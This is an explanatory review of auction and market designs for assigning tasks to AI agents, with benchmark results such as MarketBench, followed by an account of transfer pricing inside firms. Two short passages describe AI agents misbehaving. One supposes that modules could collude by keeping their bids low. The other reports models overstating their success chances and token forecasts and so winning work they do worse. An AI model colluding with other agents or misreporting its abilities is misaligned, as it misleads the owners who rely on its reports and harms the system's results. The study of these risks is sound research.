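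Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their other experiments. They rejected the second-price rule because it has no limit on subsidies, and the credit-conserving rule because it often leaves earlier modules too little to cover their costs. The table suggests that the first-price and credit-conserving rules may differ less than this implies, since a first-price bidder that knows its rival's value also pays only about 6. An uncertain bidder would have to bid higher for safety, and the seller would receive the extra.

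### Language models in the market

In the language-model experiments, the models do not change, and a small network attached to each agent learns what to bid. The network estimates the value of the current state and bids a fraction of it. In the method that worked best, mirror descent, the agent lowers the fraction after winning and raises it after losing.

For the News Market test, Gemp and colleagues generated 1,000 fictional corporate and scientific controversies, so that no model could answer from memory. They spread the facts of each case over four collections: encyclopedia articles, technical journals, news and social media. Two agents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and a sales agent could buy the collected facts and write the answer. Each question in the HotpotQA test requires facts from two of ten paragraphs. There, ten agents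 could each read one paragraph, and three others could answer.

The baseline was a single agent that planned its own searches. All the market's agents in these two tests used the small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Costs are in cents per task and include the cost of the central assessor described below.

| Method | News Market, correct | Cost | HotpotQA, correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
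| Single agent, large model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market, bids learned by PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Market, bids learned by mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |

On News Market, the better version came within about five points of the large model's accuracy at a tenth of the cost. It was also 25 points more accurate than the single small agent, at about three times the cost. However, the market had been trained on this kind of question while the single agents worked from a fixed prompt, so some of the gain may come from training rather than trade. On HotpotQA, the market only matched the small agent's accuracy, at eight times the cost, although each searcher could see only one paragraph.

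The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that modules will learn to reach it. The PPO result is relevant because Chang and colleagues had also trained their bidders with PPO. Early in training, low bids often win and bring large profits, which raises the average that PPO compares each choice against. Once rivals bid more, an agent has to raise its own bid to win. If the higher bid still loses, the agent earns nothing, and if it wins, it earns less than its earlier average. Both outcomes fall below the average, so PPO pushes the bid down. The News Market agents took 1.85 steps per task under PPO, compared with 3.12 under mirror descent.

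Gemp and colleagues successfully used PPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Three agents could propose a solution, three could check it and three could revise it, all using the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash model. A submitter bid against the checkers and revisers, and handed in the current answer if it won. Work on the answer therefore continued only if a checker or reviser outbid the submitter.

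| Method on Omni-MATH | Correct | Revisions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always two revisions | 71.80% | 2 |
| Prompted router (a model that decides when to revise) | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction scored 2.24 points higher than the router. The standard errors imply a test set of about 1,000 problems, so the auction solved roughly 20 more. Gemp and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but the router was a prompted model that had not been trained on the task. Both methods scored higher than always revising twice, with far less work. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding when to revise, which a router can also do.

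### The central assessor

These markets are less decentralised than they appear. At each step in News Market and HotpotQA, a central language model, the assessor, reads the task so far and rates every agent's usefulness from 0 to 10. An agent's bidding network receives little more than its own score as input, and is effectively a table with 12 entries. Under the assessor's instructions for News Market, the sales agent should score 0 or 1 until the necessary facts have been gathered, and agents that hold missing facts should score 8 to 10. The assessor therefore does most of the routing, while the agents learn how many credits each score is worth.

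The assessor also accounts for nearly half of the cost on News Market and about 94 per cent on HotpotQA. The published comparisons on these two tasks do not include a system that simply runs the agent with the highest score, so they don't show how much the auction adds.

Gemp and colleagues list collusion and malicious bidding as questions for future work. The risk is greatest where the market most needs competition. If the two test modules learned to keep their bids low, the search module would receive as little as it would from a lone buyer, and they would hold on to the credits it needs. Chang and colleagues' experiments could not show how rivals might come to cooperate over time, because the copies shared one bidding network and each learned only from the current auction.

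### How much a first-price auction can lose

Bidders in a first-price auction bid less than the item is worth to them, so it does not always go to the bidder who values it most. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much value this can waste when AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. It measures the price of anarchy, which is the total value at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value. Earlier work had shown that this ratio is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, for a single first-price auction. Several of the paper's researchers also worked on the translation and News Market experiments.

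A close rival raises this guarantee. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the expected best value, the auction secures at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best total. Competition between the two keeps the winning bid, and so the value of the outcome, above the floor of α. Bidders can then waste at most 37 per cent of whatever lies above it. With α at one half, the guarantee rises from 63 to 82 per cent.

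Real rivals are not always so reliable. If two models reach 90 per cent of the average best value on at least 90 per cent of prompts, Trivedi and colleagues can guarantee no more than the original 63 per cent. The guarantee rises to about 74 per cent with four such models and about 84 per cent with sixteen. If the bidders' values are independent, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e², or about 86 per cent, and they show that it weakens only gradually as values become slightly dependent.

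Actual losses may be far smaller. Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 language models, using records of how well each had answered more than 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible value, and 98.8 per cent when they searched for a bad equilibrium. A router that sent each type of prompt to the model with the best average on that type achieved 89.4 per cent. Some of the auction's lead reflects better information, because the simulation gave each model a good estimate of its own chances on each prompt, and the router lacked these estimates.

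The worst of four small markets, with one strong model and three weak, specialised ones, lost 5.1 per cent of the best possible value in the bad equilibrium. Replacing one of the weak models with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8 per cent. The owner can also enter a model of its own that always bids exactly what the prompt is worth to it. This would be one way to address the problem of a lone buyer, because it would set a minimum price at each step.

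These guarantees cover the value of the result, not the price, and apply to one auction per prompt among bidders that have already found their best strategies. If all bidders shade equally, a single auction loses no value, because the right one still wins. In a chain, however, the price is the previous module's income. The winners in the four small markets shaded their bids by 12 to 29 per cent on average. If every buyer in a chain shaded by 20 per cent and the work itself cost nothing, a final reward of 10 credits would bring 8 to the module before last, 6.40 to the one before it and 5.12 to the one before that. Early steps with real costs could then become unprofitable even though each auction picked the right winner. Firms have a similar problem, double marginalisation, in which two linked sellers each add a mark-up and output ends up too low. Trivedi and colleagues leave guarantees about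 revenue to future work.

### Trading separate goods

In all these markets, the whole task has one owner at a time. While the search module drafts a fix, a module that could write the release notes has to wait, and every bidder must value the entire task. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this a deep market and propose a wide one, which divides the state of the task into separate goods. In the software-writing system, the goods might be the bug report, individual files of code and the test results. Each module would buy only the goods it needs, change only what it owns and sell the results, so many modules could work at once and each would have to estimate only the value of its own inputs.

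Those estimates can be simple if the prices of finished goods are stable. If one more draft gives the test module half a working fix on average, and a working fix sells for 10 credits, the draft is worth 5 credits before testing costs. The same calculation gives the value of whatever went into the draft. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that this is the chain rule of calculus, which also underlies backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks. Backpropagation traces an error back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and a wide market would pass prices back through its trades in the same way.

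Language models could use a simpler version, in which agents bid for the right to read part of a shared set of messages. A buyer would need to see a message to know its value, but could then use it without paying. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest having another model inspect the message and bid for the buyer, then erasing that model's working memory.

Two problems remain unsolved. Finding prices for many goods at once is often computationally intractable, particularly when goods are useful only together, as processors and memory are. Ownership is hard to define when modules see only part of the state, because it is unclear who owns the parts that no module observes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that finds the prices, leave the design of property rights open, and report no experiments.

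## Language models as bidders: self-knowledge and the comparison with a central router

A module that bids for a task must estimate its chance of success and its costs before it starts work, and auction theory usually assumes that it can. Trivedi and colleagues suppose that each model knows, or can estimate, the quality and cost of its answer to a prompt. They see this as an advantage over a router, a central controller that picks a module for each task. A router needs measurements of every candidate, which become harder to maintain as candidates are added. But if the modules cannot judge their own chances, their bids add nothing to the owner's measurements.

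Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models have this self-knowledge, and what happens to a market if they don't.

### When a market beats a fixed assignment

Fradkin and Krishnan start with a simple model in which an owner gains a fixed value if one of two agents completes a task. One agent is better on average but costs more to run. Each agent suits some tasks better than others, and it learns before bidding whether it can do the task at hand. The owner pays only for success, so an agent that would fail does not bid, and the owner hires the cheapest bidder.

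Suppose a repair is worth 10 credits to the owner. The cheap agent costs 1 credit to run and succeeds half the time. The strong agent costs 3 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the two succeed or fail independently.

| Rule | Chance of success | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap agent | 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Always the strong agent | 80% | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Both at once | 90% | 4.00 | 5.00 |
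| Cheap agent first, strong agent if it fails | 90% | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| Market of agents that know their abilities | 90% | 1.70 | 7.30 |

Fradkin and Krishnan prove that such a market never does worse than the first three rules. They do not compare it with the fourth, which requires testing the cheap agent's work before the strong agent starts. A contract that pays only for success requires the same test. In the example, the market beats the best fixed assignment by 2.30 credits. Retrying accounts for 1.50 of those credits, and self-knowledge adds the other 0.80 by preventing attempts that would fail.

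If the agents know only their average success rates, which the owner can also measure, the market loses its advantage over a well-informed router. Fradkin and Krishnan accept that perfect self-knowledge is too strong an assumption. For the market to keep its advantage, an agent needs only to know something about the particular task that the owner doesn't.

### Ninety-three repairs

The benchmark uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, with automated tests that check whether a fix works. Six models saw the description of each bug and the commands that would test the fix. Each model estimated its probability of fixing the bug in one attempt and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with the models' results.

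| Model | Average claimed chance | Tasks passed | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

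The models had similar pass rates, between 75.3 and 80.6 per cent, but the rates they claimed ranged from 61.4 to 92.9 per cent. All six underestimated their token use. Gemini used 31 times as many tokens as it had forecast, and even GPT-5.2-pro, the closest, used 50 per cent more than it had forecast.

If a model's stated probabilities were wrong on average, they would be easy to correct if the model could still tell easy tasks from hard ones. Fradkin and Krishnan measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Only the two Claude models scored better than a forecaster who gave the average pass rate for every task, and the better of the two improved on that forecaster's score by only 6 per cent.

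The test may slightly understate how well the models can forecast their own performance. They made their repairs in an environment where they could run tests and revise their work over many steps, but the forecasting prompt did not describe that environment. A forecast for a single attempt without feedback would reasonably give fewer tokens and a lower chance of success. The models' makers have since released newer versions, which may forecast their own performance better.

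Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's summary, for example, showed that it had passed 81.5 per cent of them while claiming 76.6 per cent, and had typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it forecast. The summaries raised the six models' average claim from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the true 79.0. But the models' combined Brier score was still about 2 per cent worse than that of the constant forecast. The summaries gave the models their averages, which the owner already knew, and the models still showed little ability to predict their results on individual tasks.

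### What an overconfident bidder wins

To see how these errors affect an auction, Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into a break-even bid, the lowest payment at which the model would expect not to lose money:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is the model's stated chance of success. The model receives its bid only if it succeeds, and pays a penalty if it fails. At the break-even bid, the expected payment p × bid exactly covers the token cost and the expected penalty.

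The penalty was $2. Each auction had one bidder and a secret reserve price drawn at random between $0 and $1. The model got the task if it bid less than the reserve. The reserve also set the payment, so the model had no reason to misstate its break-even price. Leaving out token costs, a claimed 92.9 per cent chance of success gives a bid of 15 cents, which should win about 85 per cent of auctions, while a claim of 63.2 per cent gives a bid of $1.16, which can never win.

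Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 84.6 per cent of its auctions, while GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent, on the few tasks where it was more confident. Yet both models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks. If each had stated 80.6 per cent confidence every time, both would have bid about 48 cents and won roughly half of their auctions.

GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 a task, but would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini earned $0.303, the most of the six models, but that profit seems to leave out penalties. If Gemini's failures were spread evenly over the tasks it won, penalties would have cost it about $0.33 a task, more than its profit. Giving the models summaries of their records hardly changed the average profit, which went from $0.085 to $0.082.

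Competition might eventually favour better forecasters. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, which simulates a labour market of language models, lists accurate self-assessment among three capabilities of successful agents. But until the market bankrupts overconfident bidders or discounts their bids, they take work from the accurate ones.

### The market and the router

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks. Each of the six models could offer to do a repair, stating its price and its chance of success. The operator ranked the offers by

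score = p × (90 − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost,

where 90 credits is the value of a successful repair. The best-scoring model made one attempt, without being able to run tests. If it failed, the next-best model tried.

The penalty for failure was proportional to 0.5 + p, where p was the model's claimed probability of success. This was meant to discourage overconfidence, since a model that claimed more lost more when it failed. But the score used for ranking weighted the penalty by 1 − p, and the product of the two falls as p rises above a quarter. A higher claim therefore still helped a model win, and the larger penalty could restrain only a model that knew it was exaggerating.

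| Arrangement | Repairs that worked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market in which bidders knew their records | 28 |

In the first comparison, the market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 alone did not, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market did not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The market also had an advantage unrelated to bidding, because its second attempt always came from a different model.

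To separate the effect of bidding from the effect of having several different models, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a router and kept everything else the same. In one call, GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks using their descriptions, along with the models' names, hints about the models' costs and summaries of their reputations. The router solved 27 tasks, compared with 23 in a matched run of the market. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the market's earlier lead over GPT-5.2 came mainly from having several different models. They attribute the market's drop in the second run mostly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids won it tasks that other models would have done better.

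When the bidders started from their own past pass rates and raised their claims only if a task looked unusually easy, the corrected market solved 28 tasks, one more than the router. The comparison is too noisy to rank them. The first two market runs had nominally the same set-up but differed by six tasks, more than the gap between the router and either the second run or the corrected market. Fradkin and Krishnan say that any single run on 50 tasks, including their own, is imprecise.

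The quality of the tools mattered more than the choice between market and router. GPT-5.2 solved 35 of the tasks when run in a different program with twice the time limit, but it used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the market and 4.4 million for GPT-5.2 alone in the original setup. The market used more tokens than the single model partly because several bidders had to read each task before work began.

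Krishnan also compared a market with a central manager on 15 hand-written tasks, in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. The manager split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. The market scored 7.2 out of 10 at a total cost of $1.34, a strong model working alone scored 7.2 for $1.69, and the manager scored 6.7 for $5.33. The market's lead came largely from one probability problem that only its runs answered correctly, and it had the best result on only one of the five coding tasks. The experiment is evidence against dividing up work that belongs together. It is less informative about a router that gives each whole task to one model, the arrangement that solved 27 tasks in *MarketBench*.

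### Plans as bids

A module can show what it would do with a task instead of stating its chance of success. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, built a system in which the bids are short plans. They used four versions of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on web-research and coding tasks. On tasks that take a person no more than six seconds, the smallest model succeeded about nine tenths as often as the largest. On the hardest group, which take a person up to an hour, it succeeded only 25 per cent as often in research and 17 per cent in coding. Its tokens cost about a seventh as much, so there is money to save by sending it the easy tasks. The system works as follows:

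1. Each model writes a plan for the task.
2. The system estimates the plan's cost from its length and the model's price per token, and its value from the other models' assessments and some simple predictors.
3. The plan with the best balance of value and cost provisionally wins.
4. Models cheaper than the provisional winner may revise their plans, using similar plans that won or lost in earlier auctions.
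5. The system scores the plans again, and the final winner carries out its plan.

Compared with always using the largest model, this cut use of that model by 52 per cent and total cost by 35 per cent, while slightly raising the success rate. Routers that saw only the task descriptions did worse than the largest model, failed to reduce costs, or, often, both. The smallest models won more often as the memory of past auctions grew, which Alazraki and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models were learning from experience.

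Fradkin and Krishnan object that this is not a market in their sense, because the models do not price their own chances of success and costs under a rule that rewards honesty. A central scoring rule judges instead, so no model needs an accurate estimate of its own ability. The results therefore favour a router with better information, since a plan, unlike a description of the task, contains evidence about how a model would handle that particular task.

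Fradkin and Krishnan expect a mixture of bidding and central judgement to work best. The owner would weigh each bid by the accuracy of the bidder's past claims, much as advertising auctions combine an advertiser's bid with the advertisement's predicted relevance. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) take a similar approach in *Agora*, which auctions the steps of a problem to models and tools based on calibrated confidence instead of raw claims. They report that it matched or outperformed single models, and routers choosing from the same candidates, on five main benchmarks.

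### Contractors with private costs

Other work in 2026 made a stronger case for markets by requiring less of the bidders. In *Markets, not planners* (August 2026), Xiao Liu and colleagues propose a market in which contractors subcontract parts of their tasks. According to Gemp and colleagues, a central model estimates what the work is worth, and the participants estimate only their own costs. Contracts are awarded by reverse auction, in which sellers bid for a job and the lowest price wins.

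Suppose the search module has won a contract to repair a fault. It could test the repair itself for 5 credits or invite bids. One test module bids 2 credits and another bids 3. Under the second-price rule, the lower bidder gets the job and receives 3 credits, so the search module saves 2. If the test modules estimate their costs accurately, neither gains by overstating them.

*Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, an undated poster by Haoyang Li, Songwei Li, Xiao Liu and colleagues, describes a market of this kind. For each job, a separate language model chooses among the offers by weighing price against reputation. The winning agent can do the work, subcontract parts of it, or buy a licence to a solution that another agent has published after an earlier success. In simulation, the market completed more tasks than a central planner, and the licences cut the market's costs. The researchers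 say they will report results on real tasks later.

Bidders that report only their costs still have to forecast them, and the models in *MarketBench* did this badly. Five of the six used more than twice as many tokens as they had predicted. If the test modules bid a tenth of what the job really costs them, the contractor will hand out work that it could have done more cheaply itself.

Bidders may find it easier to estimate their average cost than the cost of each task. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), companies that run language models bid their best estimate of their average cost per query. The platform learns which companies meet a required quality and, with high probability, sends almost all queries to the cheapest of them. That company's average profit margin approaches the difference between its cost and the next-cheapest company's. In the experiments, the margin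 ranged from 10 to 71 per cent, depending on the task and the required quality. A buyer dealing with separate companies has to pay this margin because it cannot see their accounts.

### What an owner cannot read off

An owner that runs all the modules itself knows what they cost, because it pays for their processor time. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, also treat costs as known, but in a network of agents with separate owners. Their platform multiplies the number of tokens each agent uses by known prices and treats the result as the agent's true cost. It holds an auction only to get users to report honestly what a task is worth to them.

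The IEMAS platform also predicts each agent's cost, speed and quality from past results, and it records the last prompt the agent processed in each conversation. An agent can reuse its earlier computation if a new prompt begins with the same text, so if the first 8,000 of the new prompt's 10,000 tokens match, sending it to that agent saves much of the work. The log gives the platform the kind of local, short-lived information that Hayek thought a central office would miss, such as news of a ship about to sail half empty. In simulations, the whole system cut average costs by 35 per cent and delays by a factor of up to 2.9 compared with other schedulers.

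In *MarketBench*, the operator had more information than the bidders, since it had to tell them how often they usually succeeded. Fradkin and Krishnan anticipate the objection that a few well-known models have little private information. They answer that nobody can fully predict from a model's design whether it will solve a given task or how many tokens it will need. But this gives the model private information only if the model can make those predictions itself, and their own results suggest that the models mostly couldn't. Their stronger answer is that an agent consists of a model together with its tools, its working environment and whatever its operator has given it, so a buyer who is not the operator lacks information about the agent.

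Within one system, a module's private information is most likely to be what it has learned while working. Krishnan points out in the Strange Loop Canon essay that freshly started copies of a model are effectively the same but diverge as they read different files, write different notes and use different tools. He expects markets to become much more useful once models keep learning after their release.

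The owner can store all of these notes, but reading them uses computation. Suppose ten modules have each worked for a day on a different part of a large program and hold 100,000 tokens of code and notes in working memory. To have the same information, a router would have to read a million tokens before assigning one repair. Each module could instead assess the repair using material it has already processed and reply with a single number. If the modules share the owner's goal, that number need not be a bid backed by money.

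The experiments have not yet tested this case. The bidders in *MarketBench* had not worked on the projects they were asked to repair, and in some runs they had a summary of their past results.

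## Transfer prices between the divisions of a firm

Firms had to set prices for the work one part did for another long before anyone auctioned tasks to software. *The Relevance of Project Cost Information in a Modern Pharmaceuticals Company* (Kirby, 2007) traces the problem to the 1920s, when large corporations split into divisions that were each responsible for their own profit. If an engine division supplies a car division, only the car division has paying customers, so without a transfer price the engine division would show costs and no income.

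The transfer price doesn't change the firm's total profit on a given number of engines, because one division's payment is the other's income. But the managers' pay depends largely on their own division's profit, so the price affects how many engines the car division orders and how much each division spends on improving its work.

### Hirshleifer's rule

*On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) showed that the internal price should equal the supplying division's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If the firm could sell that unit in a competitive outside market, its marginal cost includes the lost sale, so the internal price should be the market price.

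Suppose a supplying division makes a part for 20 credits. A sales division turns each part into a finished product at no further cost, and can sell Q products at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each extra sale lowers the price of all the others, so it adds only 100 − 2Q to revenue. A single firm would sell until this added revenue fell to the part's cost of 20, at 40 products. It would charge 60 for each and earn a profit of 40 × (60 − 20) = 1,600. If the sales division can buy parts at 20, it will also choose to sell 40.

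If the supplying division sets its own price, t, the sales division orders (100 − t)/2 parts. The supplier then earns (t − 20)(100 − t)/2, which is highest when t is 60. The sales division adds a mark-up and charges customers 80.

| Price of the part | Products sold | Supplier's profit | Sales division's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (marginal cost) | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
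| 40 | 30 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 60 (supplier's choice) | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

This effect, called double marginalisation, costs the firm 400 credits even though both managers know the demand and the cost and neither has lied. Baldenius notes in *Internal Pricing* (2009) that whenever demand is linear, a supplier that sets a single price per unit sells exactly half of the efficient quantity.

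A flat fee can remove the loss. If the supplier charges 20 for each part plus 800 for the period, the sales division still orders 40 parts, because the fee is the same whatever it orders. Each division then earns 800. This resembles the retainers that Drexler and Miller wanted seldom-used objects to charge their clients. But whoever sets the fee has to know roughly what the sales division can afford, since it would refuse a fee above 1,600.

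### What head office doesn't know

Baldenius explains that Hirshleifer's rule is hard to apply because head office usually lacks the information to work out each product's marginal cost. The supplying division's managers have the best information, but in the example they earn 800 if head office believes the cost is 60 and nothing if they admit it is 20.

Hirshleifer wanted the supplier to give the buyer a full schedule of its marginal costs. Kirby points out that both divisions could abuse this. If each additional part costs more to make, a buyer with the schedule can lower the price by ordering less than it needs. The supplier has a reason to let its costs rise or to limit its capacity, because either raises the price.

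The rule also makes the supplier's accounts misleading. Suppose the supplier has an additional fixed factory cost of 500 credits. The firm still makes 1,100, but at a price of 20 the supplier records a loss of 500. That loss would suggest closing the supplier, but the firm would earn nothing without it.

Finally, the rule assumes that neither division's activity affects the other's costs or customers, except through the number of parts they trade. Hirshleifer suggested internal taxes and subsidies where it does. Head office would have to calculate them, and in doing so would take back many of the decisions it had delegated. In the 1960s and 1970s, other researchers designed procedures in which head office and the divisions exchange trial prices and plans until the prices and plans agree. Kirby reports that a 1990 survey by Borkowski found no firm using such mathematical methods.

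### Prices based on cost, bargaining and the market

Most firms use one of three methods instead. Under cost-based pricing, the buyer pays the supplier's cost, sometimes with a mark-up. Head office finds actual costs hard to check, so many firms use a standard cost, a figure agreed in advance. The supplying division usually sets or influences that figure and can inflate it by shifting shared overheads onto the parts it sells internally. In the example, a supplier free to set any figure would report a "cost" of 60, and double marginalisation would return.

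Even with honest accounts, the form of the mark-up can determine whether the supplier gains from letting its costs rise. Suppose the supplier receives its actual cost plus 10 per cent. At a cost of 20, the price is 22, the sales division orders 39 parts and the supplier earns 78. If the supplier lets its cost rise to 30, the price rises to 33 and orders fall to 33.5, but the supplier earns 100.50. The firm's profit falls from 1,599 to about 1,223. With a fixed mark-up of 2 credits per part, the same waste would reduce the supplier's earnings from 78 to 68. Baldenius, following work by Sahay, therefore recommends setting mark-ups as amounts of money rather than percentages.

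Under negotiated pricing, managers who both know all the facts have an incentive to agree on 40 parts, which maximizes their joint profit. But bargaining can discourage investments made beforehand. Suppose the supplier could buy a machine for 300 credits that cuts its unit cost from 20 to 10. The divisions' joint profit before paying for the machine would rise from 1,600 to 2,025, so the firm would gain 125. If the managers always split profits equally, the supplier gets only 212.50 of the extra 425, which is less than the machine's price, so it does not buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

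A buying division that invests gains less when the supplier sets the price than when the two divisions negotiate it. If advertising by the sales division raised demand to P = 110 − Q, joint profit under equal bargaining would again rise by 425, and the sales division would keep half of the gain. If the supplier set the price, it would raise the price from 60 to 65, and the sales division would keep only 106.25. Baldenius reports that, for straight-line demand and divisions with the same investment costs, negotiation beats supplier-set prices whenever the supplier's share of the gains is between a quarter and three quarters.

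Under market-based pricing, the buying division pays what outsiders pay, which protects the buyer only if the outside market is competitive. Many internal parts are specialised, and the supplying division may be the only one that makes them. *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) studies such a supplier, which sets one price for outside customers and must charge the sales division either that price or that price less a fixed discount.

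Suppose the supplier can make only 48 parts, and outside customers will buy 100 − p of them at a price of p credits. At a price of 68, outside customers take 32 parts and the firm's sales division takes 16. The sales division's last part adds 68 to the firm's revenue, while the last part sold outside adds only 36, because selling it meant lowering the price for all outside customers. With an internal discount of 24 credits, the supplier raises the outside price to 76, the sales division pays 52, and each side takes 24 parts. The firm's revenue rises from 3,520 to 3,648. The sales division gains 320 and the supplier loses 192, so head office has to impose the discount.

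Baldenius and Reichelstein prove that a suitable discount on internal sales always raises the firm's profit if the supplier is at full capacity. If outside demand always falls by ε per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent, the best discount is 1/ε of the outside price, or 25 per cent when ε is 4. Head office then needs to know only how sensitive outside customers are to price. Firms usually justify their discounts by saying that internal sales cost less to make, but the result does not depend on this.

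An internal discount can reduce a firm's profit when the supplying division has spare capacity. Suppose the sales division needs exactly 100 parts and can pay up to 70 each, while outside demand is the same as before and each part costs 20 to make. The supplier charges everyone 70, although it would earn more from outside buyers at 60. If head office orders a discount of 10 for the sales division, the supplier raises its outside price to 80. The sales division still pays 70, and profit on outside sales falls from 1,500 to 1,200.

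### Bargaining with private information

Negotiated prices work less well when each manager knows something the other doesn't. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and it is uncertain whether the buyer values it more, no bargaining procedure guarantees that every worthwhile trade happens. The proof assumes that either side can refuse to trade and that no third party subsidizes them.

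Two divisions can fail to make a worthwhile trade because each gains by slightly misstating its cost or value. Suppose a part's cost to the supplier and its value to the buyer can each be anything from 0 to 100 credits, with all amounts equally likely. Both submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the supplier asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 8.33. If the part costs 40 and is worth 60, the supplier asks for 51.67 and the buyer offers 48.33, so they don't trade and the firm misses a gain of 20 credits.

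In this equilibrium, the divisions trade only when the part is worth at least 25 more than it costs. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure satisfying their conditions does better in this case.

A firm can escape the theorem, because head office can add money. Vickrey's approach would charge the buyer 40 and pay the supplier 60, with head office supplying the other 20. Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb worked out a scheme of this type for divisionalised firms in the 1970s. In the case of the part that costs 20, it would work as follows:

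1. The supplier reports its cost and the sales division reports its demand.
2. Head office orders the quantity with the highest joint profit according to these reports.
3. Each manager's score is their own division's actual result plus the result that the other division's report implies at that quantity.

If both divisions are honest, head office orders 40 parts. The supplier's score is the reported revenue of 2,400 minus its own costs of 800 (20 per part), or 1,600. If it claims a cost of 60 per part, head office orders 20 parts and its score falls to 1,600 − 400 = 1,200. If it claims a cost of 0, head office orders 50 parts and its score is 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500. Honesty gives the supplier the highest score because its score is the firm's whole profit, calculated from the supplier's true cost.

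The two scores give each manager a reason to report honestly, but together they count the firm's profit twice. They add up to 3,200 when the firm has made 1,600, so bonuses tied to them cost more than bonuses tied to profit. Head office can subtract a sum from each score, but that sum must not depend on the manager's own report, and in general no such deductions make the scores always add up to the profit. Managers can also agree to raise each other's scores. If the sales division adds 500 to every revenue figure it reports, head office orders the same quantity, the supplier's score rises by 500, and the sales division loses nothing.

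Kirby describes a simpler form of double counting, the dual price, which the accountants Ronen and McKinney suggested in 1970. It credits both divisions with the gains from their trade. A rough version charges the buyer the production cost and credits the supplier with the outside market price. Kirby warns that when both managers profit from a trade, they may expand it beyond what is good for the firm.

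### How firms combine prices with orders

Surveys show that firms prefer simple methods. Baldenius and Reichelstein cite several surveys in which between 30 and 45 per cent of firms based internal prices on market prices. In one, by Price Waterhouse in 1984, 17 per cent used the outside price unchanged and 27 per cent adjusted it. Eden's review of why multinationals set transfer prices puts the share of cost-based prices at about two thirds. Few firms seem to follow Hirshleifer's rule. *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment* (Bonin, 1978) reports that both Western corporations and socialist planned economies more often used some form of average cost.

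These figures are weak evidence about which method coordinates divisions best, because multinational firms also use transfer prices to report taxable profits in different countries. *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein, 2003) reports that most appear to use a single set of prices for both purposes. It cites a survey in which 77 per cent of a "best practices" group of large companies kept separate books for tax and management, compared with 25 per cent of other firms. Tax rules exclude negotiated prices, so a firm with one set of books can't use them.

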